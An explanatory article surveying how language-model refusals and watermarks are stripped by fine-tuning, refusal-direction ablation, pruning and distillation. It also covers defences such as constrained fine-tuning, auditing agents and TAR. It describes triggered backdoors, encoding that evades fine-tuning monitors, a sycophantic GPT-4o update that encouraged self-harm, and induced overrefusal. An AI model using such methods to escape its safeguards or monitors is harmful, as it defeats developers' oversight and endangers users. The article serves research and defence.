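# Resistance of AI model safeguards and watermarks to removal by fine-tuning, pruning or extraction

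## Model safeguards, watermarks and the people who try to remove them

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also hide watermarks in a model's output, or in the model itself, so that someone can later show that a machine wrote a text or that one company's product is a copy of another's. Other people can often undo these protections. Anyone with a copy of the model can retrain or edit it, and a customer can retrain it through a service the developer sells. Someone without either option can ask the model many questions and train a new one on the answers. Researchers on tamper resistance study how much effort each method takes and how much of the model's usefulness remains afterward.

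### How developers build a model, and how others change it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies those lists by the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights aren't labeled by what they do, and no single weight stores a piece of knowledge, such as the recipe for a poison, or a behavior, such as refusing to provide that recipe.

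Pretraining gives the weights their values. The developer starts from random numbers, has the model predict the next token of a text, measures the error (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. One such shift is a training step. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the rule in its simplest form is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ).

The texts run to trillions of tokens, and a model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved problems in protecting downloadable models.

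After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. The developer then gives it safety training, using examples of refusals and good answers, and ratings of its replies by people or other models. This takes far less data than pretraining. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, as when a hospital trains a model on its own discharge letters. Most of the trouble with safeguards arises because the same rule changes the weights whether the examples show refusal or compliance.

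Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so people usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. The user freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. The resulting adapter is a small file that people can share separately from the model.

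Three further operations change a model's weights for everyday reasons unrelated to safety. Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero to make the model smaller or faster. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits. Model merging combines two related models, most simply by averaging their weights, to get some of the abilities of both. All three alter the weights that a safeguard or watermark depends on, so they can remove it even when nobody is trying to.

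In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them, without changing the original. The second model has its own weights, and whether it inherits the original's refusals or watermarks depends on what those answers contained.

### What there is to remove

A safeguard here means a property trained into a model to prevent harmful use. The most common safeguard is refusal, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so someone removing it only has to get the model to stop refusing. A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out, in which case an attacker has to train the model on it. Companies that run models on their own servers usually add separate filters that check questions and answers, and these work well enough there. A developer who publishes a model's weights can include the filters, but Casper and colleagues observe that a user can trivially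 switch them off.

An output watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text, images or sound. A detector, usually using a secret key, checks whether the pattern appears more often than chance would allow. In text, the program that chooses the next token commonly adds the pattern, so anyone who runs the weights at home can avoid the watermark by using a different program, without attacking the model. Researchers have therefore tried to make weight-carried watermarks, which the weights produce no matter who runs them. People can also attack an output watermark by rewriting the text or altering the image, without touching the model.

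An ownership mark is a pattern that a model's maker hides in the weights or behaviour, such as an odd reply to a question nobody else would think to ask, and later looks for in a suspect product. Whoever tries to remove this kind of mark is likely to be a business that has taken the model in breach of its licence, stolen it or distilled it, and wants to sell the result as its own work.

The three protections fail in different ways and need different tests. For example, a model can stop refusing harmful requests but keep its ownership mark. The mark would let the maker prove where a dangerous copy came from, but wouldn't prevent anyone from using it.

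### Who removes it

Security researchers describe the person they are defending against in a threat model. For AI models it has four main parts: access, budget, knowledge and goal. Budget covers data, training steps, computing power and the number of tries. The usual cases look like this:

| Access | Budget | Knowledge of the defence or detector key | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | One person's time; repeated tries | None beyond the answers | Get a harmful answer from an unchanged model |
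| Questions only | An hour of editing, or a rewriting program | No key, though perhaps a public detector to test against | Pass off machine-written text as human |
| Questions only | Very many paid queries, then the cost of training a second model | Little or none | Copy the model's abilities and leave its refusals and marks behind |
| A fine-tuning service | A file of examples and the provider's fee | Knows that the provider may screen the data, but not how | Obtain a model that no longer refuses, on the provider's own machines |
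| Full weights | A cheap computer and ready-made software | Little or none | Remove refusals from a small model and keep it useful |
| Full weights | Rented servers, specialists, many training runs | Has read the paper that describes the defence | Teach the model dangerous knowledge that its developer left out |
| Full weights | Rented servers | Suspects an ownership mark; has no key | Sell the model as original work |
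| Full weights or a fine-tuning service | An ordinary business project | None, and no interest in it | Improve the model at a harmless task; the safeguard goes by accident |

Users can also remove safeguards by accident. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. In some of the studies in their survey, researchers undid safeguards through a developer's own fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. Unlike an attacker, a firm that has just fine-tuned a model to sort invoices probably won't check whether it still refuses harmful requests, and may release it to the public.

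Cryptographers have a rule from the nineteenth century that one should assume the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. The rule applies easily to watermarks and ownership marks, which have keys, but a model's refusals have no key to keep secret. Everything that makes an open-weight model refuse is in the file the attacker has downloaded, so a safeguard is weak if it depends on the attacker not knowing the published research.

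Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 95 times in 100. A tester who asks once has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer and may call the model robust. A user who asks 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the tries are independent. Someone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model until it rarely refuses. Whether the same model is robust therefore depends on the attacker, which the word "robust" doesn't specify. Britain's AI Security Institute found a mild example when it tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused, and that the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

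Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to publish such a result, though that does not make it wrong. But Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so its test applies to people who use Claude as a service. It does not show how long Claude's refusals would last if someone had the weights, and there is little reason to expect them to hold up well. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can only make this harder to do.

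### Thousands of altered models

Many people have already removed safeguards from AI models. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published in November 2026 by the news site Transformer, reported that Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags that signal missing safeguards. The most common of these tags is "abliterated", for a model whose weights someone has edited to remove its ability to refuse. Earlier in the year, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, reported over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

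The two counts do not establish a trend, because the later one includes more tags. Uploaders also choose the tags themselves, and one altered model can appear several times in different sizes and formats. Nor do the counts measure use, since people run these models on their own machines, where nobody can watch. Still, the tenfold rise since 2024 suggests that removal has become cheap. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removal used to require a senior data scientist and now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. That can only be true of small models, because a model with a trillion weights fills 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is too large to run on a cheap laptop. But Hugging Face also hosts altered versions of large models, including GLM-5.3.

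Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether they cover a model that has only stopped refusing requests. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but it left up other models by the same uploader and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why. The developer of one popular removal tool argues that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine", and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become entrenched. Such models also have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions computer security research, and a counterterrorism researcher told NPR that police might use them to simulate attacks.

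Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, objects to hosting models whose safeguards have been removed. He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees that as different from giving stripped models to everyone. This matters for tamper resistance because once one capable person uploads a stripped model, everyone else only has to download it. A defence that would stop 99 attackers in 100 therefore protects an open-weight model only until the remaining attacker shares a copy.

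A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at more than three million downloads a month.

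### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm a stripped model can do depends on how capable it was originally, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November), and the measure does not count any models the laboratories were running privately.

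Other measurements give similar lags. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of such comparisons by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month lag equals 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of a closed model from six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of one from four months earlier.

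Testers have followed hacking more closely than any other skill. On 70 short tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Both lags are shorter than most of the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on its own hacking index. Three to seven months is a fair summary of the lag for 2026, but these figures are not convincing evidence that the gap is still closing.

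AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities circulate without the safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano and colleagues had found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download. The following month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

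## Why further training removes refusals

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get the model to answer again. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) observe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model often remove its refusals without adding any new ability. Researchers worked out why this takes so little effort in a series of studies between 2023 and 2024. The models in those studies are now old, and researchers have repeated only some of the findings on newer ones.

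### Ten harmful examples, or many harmless ones

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could change only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

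Before fine-tuning, the rate of harmful responses was 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.3% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised it to 88.8% and 50.0%, and a hundred examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0%. With ten examples, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and fine-tuning Llama-2 took five training steps. The developers had used thousands of examples or more to train the models to refuse. None of the fine-tuning examples appeared in the test, and ten examples are too few to teach a model 11 categories of wrongdoing, so the fine-tuning must have weakened a general tendency to refuse.

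Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. A similar collection called Dolly raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals more. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as new data overwrites it, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

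The finding about harmful examples has held up. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusal almost entirely with as few as ten harmful examples, in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The finding about harmless data is less general, since harmless data alone did only limited damage in the same experiments. In an earlier test on Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, three harmless datasets raised its rate only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. A model that a business fine-tunes for its own purposes may therefore lose a good part of its refusals or almost none, and the business has to test it to find out.

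### The first words of an answer

Part of the explanation is that refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with a short refusal, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had learned from pretraining that a text that starts with a refusal normally goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes only the first few words of an answer.

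To see whether it had done so, they compared the safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. At position k they computed

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ),

where x is the request, y_<k is the harmful answer up to that point, and π stands for a model's probabilities for the next token. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make the same prediction and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, in both Llama and Gemma. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

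A little arithmetic shows why training can stop there. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁).

Reducing the first factor to zero makes the product zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. Ordinary safety training does nothing to lower the second factor. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. When the developer instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalised for what would follow.

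Two further results fit this account. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, 57.0%. They also tracked a fine-tuning attack that used 100 harmful examples, and found that the loss and the resulting changes were largest at the opening tokens. The attack works quickly because it only has to reverse the model's behaviour on the first few tokens. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

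Later work supports the basic pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method of safety training with a staged one, measuring how strongly each suppresses every token of a harmful answer. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. So training can extend refusals deeper into an answer, but the standard method still doesn't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds a complication. It reports that a model's internal activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, though mainly when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The activations therefore carry information that the answer is harmful even while the model continues writing it.

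When Kuo and colleagues forced a fixed, generic opening on Llama-3.1-8B, however, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 13% to 20% on one set of requests, from 5% to 10% on a second and from 7% to 11% on a third. The rate rose more in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, from 15% to 30% and from 16% to 37%. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals may be deeper than Llama-2's. But the 2024 experiment used the actual beginning of a harmful answer, which is stronger than a generic opening, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

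### A direction inside the model

Refusal also has a simple form in a model's activations. A token's activations at any layer form a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these points separately over harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction from "harmless" towards "harmful". They did this for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and chose the most effective direction in each.

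When researchers erased each model's activity along the refusal direction, the model stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. When they added the direction to the activations, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the results suggest that the direction helps cause refusal, because a pattern that merely accompanied refusal would not switch it both off and on.

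Editing the weights makes the same erasure permanent, which is how "abliterated" models originated. The edit needs no training and no harmful answers, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. It is also the clearest evidence that safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, because the edit contains no chemistry and so can't have taught the model any.

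The edited models kept nearly all of their other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 79.9% before the edit. On school mathematics, its score fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. Scores dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and this model lost 2.3 points there. TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

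The paper's edits removed refusals more reliably in some models than in others. On 159 harmful requests from a standard test, the edited Qwen models complied 78% to 84% of the time, but the edited Llama-2 models only 4% to 23%. These tests used each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Without it, the Llama-2 models complied 61% to 80% of the time. The results without the prompt are the relevant ones for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model decides whether to include it.

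Later research has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse", so it may still represent the request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and vague requests, and finds a distinct direction for each. Pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, though. As it refused more bad requests, it also refused more good ones. Erasing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

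The evidence suggests that an attacker does not have to find all of those components to remove most refusals. Kuo and colleagues erased refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B and raised its rate of harmful answers from 13% to 85%, 5% to 97% and 7% to 97% on their three sets of requests. These are upper limits, because they tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. Llama-3.1 dates from 2024, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) also applies the same method to Qwen3-8B. People already share altered copies of GLM-5.3.

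### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in Llama-2-chat on how much the model's refusals depended on it and, separately, on how much its ordinary answers did. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

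Separating the two scores was essential because removing the weights with the highest refusal scores, regardless of their other uses, cut accuracy to about 35%, and the model began to lose its ability to use language. Refusal therefore shares much of its weights with the model's other abilities, and only a small set serves refusal alone. Unfortunately, altering that small set is enough for an attacker to remove refusals.

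The study counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, which overstates the attack's success because even a garbled reply would count. It tested only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, so the 3% figure may not apply to other models. Pruning a model to save memory could weaken or strengthen its safeguards, depending on which weights are removed. Removing a random 10% of the weights noticeably weakened refusals, along with the model's other abilities, while removing the weights with the least bearing on safety made the model slightly harder to manipulate.

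If so few weights carry refusal, a fine-tuning service could try to protect it by freezing them. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of the model's weights, but this worked only against fine-tuning on very few examples. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 23% when two-thirds were. After fine-tuning on a hundred examples, the rates were 94% and 89%. They suspect that training builds new routes around the frozen weights. Because refusal occupies little of the model, it is easier to delete, and the model has plenty of room to learn to do without it.

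### What a fine-tuning service can do

Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore any restriction on how to train them. A fine-tuning service keeps the weights and runs the training itself, so it can intervene before, during and after training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a four-layer defence: screening the data, mixing in safety examples, testing the finished model and filtering its answers. It also describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past all four layers by disguising the harmful data.

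The most obvious layer of defence is to screen the training data, and OpenAI's service rejects a file that contains too many examples in breach of its usage policies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 harmful examples, while GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst grade. But ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to be obedient passed every filter and still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3%.

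Mixing in safety examples means adding the provider's own refusals to the customer's fine-tuning file. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 to the harmless Alpaca data lowered it from 31.8% to 22.1%, and adding 500 lowered it slightly more. The rate fell in every case but never to its level before fine-tuning.

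A provider can also change the training rule. Since fine-tuning does most of its damage at the opening tokens, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that resists change there and leaves the rest of the answer fairly free. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over the tokens t of each example. Their version minimises

Σ_t −(2/β_t) log σ( β_t log [ π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) ] ),

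where π_θ is the model in training, π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The constant β_t sets how tightly the rule holds token t to the original model. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight,

w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t), with Δ_t = log π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

At the start the two models are identical, so Δ_t is 0, w_t is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model makes a token more likely than the old one did, Δ_t becomes negative and the weight shrinks. Suppose training has made a token about 7.4 times as likely, so that Δ_t = −2. With β_t = 2, the value they used for tokens two to five, the weight is down to 0.04 and learning at that position has nearly stopped. With β_t = 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, it is still 0.90. (The very first token had a β of 0.5.)

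Their results, as harmfulness rates:

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 harmful examples | Gemma-1.1-7B | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Harmful behaviour behind a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmless: summaries of dialogues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
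| Harmless: school mathematics | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The constraint modestly reduced performance on the customer's task for one of the models. On the summaries, Llama-2 scored 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without it. On mathematics it scored 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma lost nothing. These results are impressive for so small a change, but the attacks tested all came from the 2023 study, and none was designed to defeat the constraint.

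After training, the provider can send the finished model a set of harmful requests and decline to serve the model if it complies. This test can miss a model trained to comply mainly when a request contains a secret trigger. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test and 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger. If a model fails the test, the provider can repair it with another round of safety training, though this may undo some of the customer's fine-tuning. The provider could also strengthen the refusal direction each time the model runs, but that would probably bring back the yoga problem.

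### Why checking items one by one falls short

Most of these checks examine one training example or one answer at a time. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that better filters can't overcome the limits of this approach. Harmless answers to the same question vary in wording, and a customer can train the model to give that variation a meaning only the customer knows. Each item is then acceptable by itself, and the harm exists only in the pattern across many of them. Their attacks on OpenAI's service passed its screening and a stricter monitor of their own that caught earlier attacks.

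The demonstration only drew out answers to multiple-choice questions. A choice among four options carries two bits of information, far less than a set of instructions. The argument is still sound, and it means that a provider has to examine a fine-tuning job as a whole.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built a system to do that. A language model acts as the auditor. It reads the training file, questions the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tried it on eight kinds of attack that content screening had missed and on five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each. Access to the data together with the model made the difference:

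| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question the models, and adapt the harmful requests to what the data suggests | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summarise the whole file and run code | 56.2% |

With only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit, so the figures in the table are fragile. Removing only the auditor's ability to run code cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at that rate, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the two versions detected 60.1% and 59.5%. Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, since harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model. Even if the results are taken at face value, the auditor would flag about 18 honest customers for every attacker it caught if one job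 in 1,000 were malicious. It could be used to select jobs for human review, but hardly to reject them automatically.

*CANARY* (2026) proposes a check that uses less compute, reading the model's internal activations without generating any answers. Its premise is that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples are harmful, the damage appears in the activations before it appears in the model's output.

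Murphy and colleagues tested the defences of commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, by training them on data that made them more susceptible to manipulative prompts. They scored the models' answers to the 60 harmful requests in StrongREJECT from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1 (as useful as possible). Training on harmful examples alone raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.35. The most effective variant brought every model close to 1, and each job took a few hours and cost $50 on average. Three of four OpenAI models kept their MMLU scores afterwards, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell.

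OpenAI's service and Amazon's Bedrock, which Anthropic used, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening still helped because it forced attackers to dilute their harmful examples with harmless ones. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, undiluted data did around 50 percentage points more damage than diluted data. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points because diluted data already worked so well. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company releasing a model for fine-tuning should assume it is also releasing a version without safeguards, and should show before release that even this version couldn't cause severe harm.

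### Fine-tuning services in 2026

The largest change to these services in 2026 was OpenAI's phased withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI retired fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the subject of the 2023 experiments, on 23 October.

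OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure, so it should not be read as an admission that the service could not be defended. A customer who quoted the company's email on its user forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the aim was to save money. The closure blocks this route to OpenAI's models, but Tessl (2026), a software company, wrote on its blog that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, and that open-weight models were unaffected. Customers who move to open-weight models will train on their own machines, where no provider screens the data, adds refusals or tests the result.

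## Training a model to withstand fine-tuning attacks

A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune a model can simulate the attack during training, before release. Unlike ordinary safety training, which aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, this method aims to make the model hard to turn harmful through further training. Researchers published several such defences between 2024 and 2026. Most resisted the attacks their designers had simulated, but failed when someone ran the same attacks a few more times or used an attack that needed little compute and no training.

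### TAR: training on the attacked model

Later work often starts from Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They used it mainly to block access to dangerous knowledge, which they measured with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, and random guessing gets 25% of them right. The attacker in their threat model has the weights and fine-tunes them for about 500 steps. They exclude attackers who rely on clever prompts and those who can use a large fraction of the original pretraining compute, because the latter could train an unprotected model instead.

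TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the activations for each token of hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. This cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. TAR then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks for 750 rounds.

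Each round has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current weights and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how unsafe the copy is at several points along the attack, using hazardous text set aside for the purpose. The developer then discards the copy and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have ended in a safer model. The whole procedure minimises

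λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain),

where attack(θ) stands for the weights that a simulated attack produces from θ, E_attack averages over the simulated attacks, D_TR is hazardous text and D_retain is harmless text. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects attack(θ) requires differentiating through all 64 steps, which takes too much memory and time for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed displacement, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, so it can apply the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original weights.

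The choice of the outer loss, L_TR, mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, but the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then stayed low. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The outer loss is now lowest when the attacked copy's entropy on hazardous text is highest, and by the end of training this entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

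The second term preserves ability:

L_retain(θ) = E_x[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ].

L_LM is the usual next-token loss on harmless text x, h is the model's activations, and θ₀ is the model before the rehearsals began. The squared-distance term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of θ₀.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which differed in data, length, step size and method. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. General ability is the score on MMLU questions outside the protected subject.

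| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other defence after attacks (average) | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The protection looks strong, but it lowers general ability by 8 to 13 points, more than most developers would accept in a product. A smaller λ_TR reduces this loss. In biosecurity, cutting it from 4 to 1 raised general ability to 62.5% but let the attacks recover more, 39.9% on average. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and left its hazardous knowledge almost unchanged. But when TAR does hold against an attack, the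 attacked model also loses much of its general ability, so an honest customer whose data happened to include protected material could end up with a bad model.

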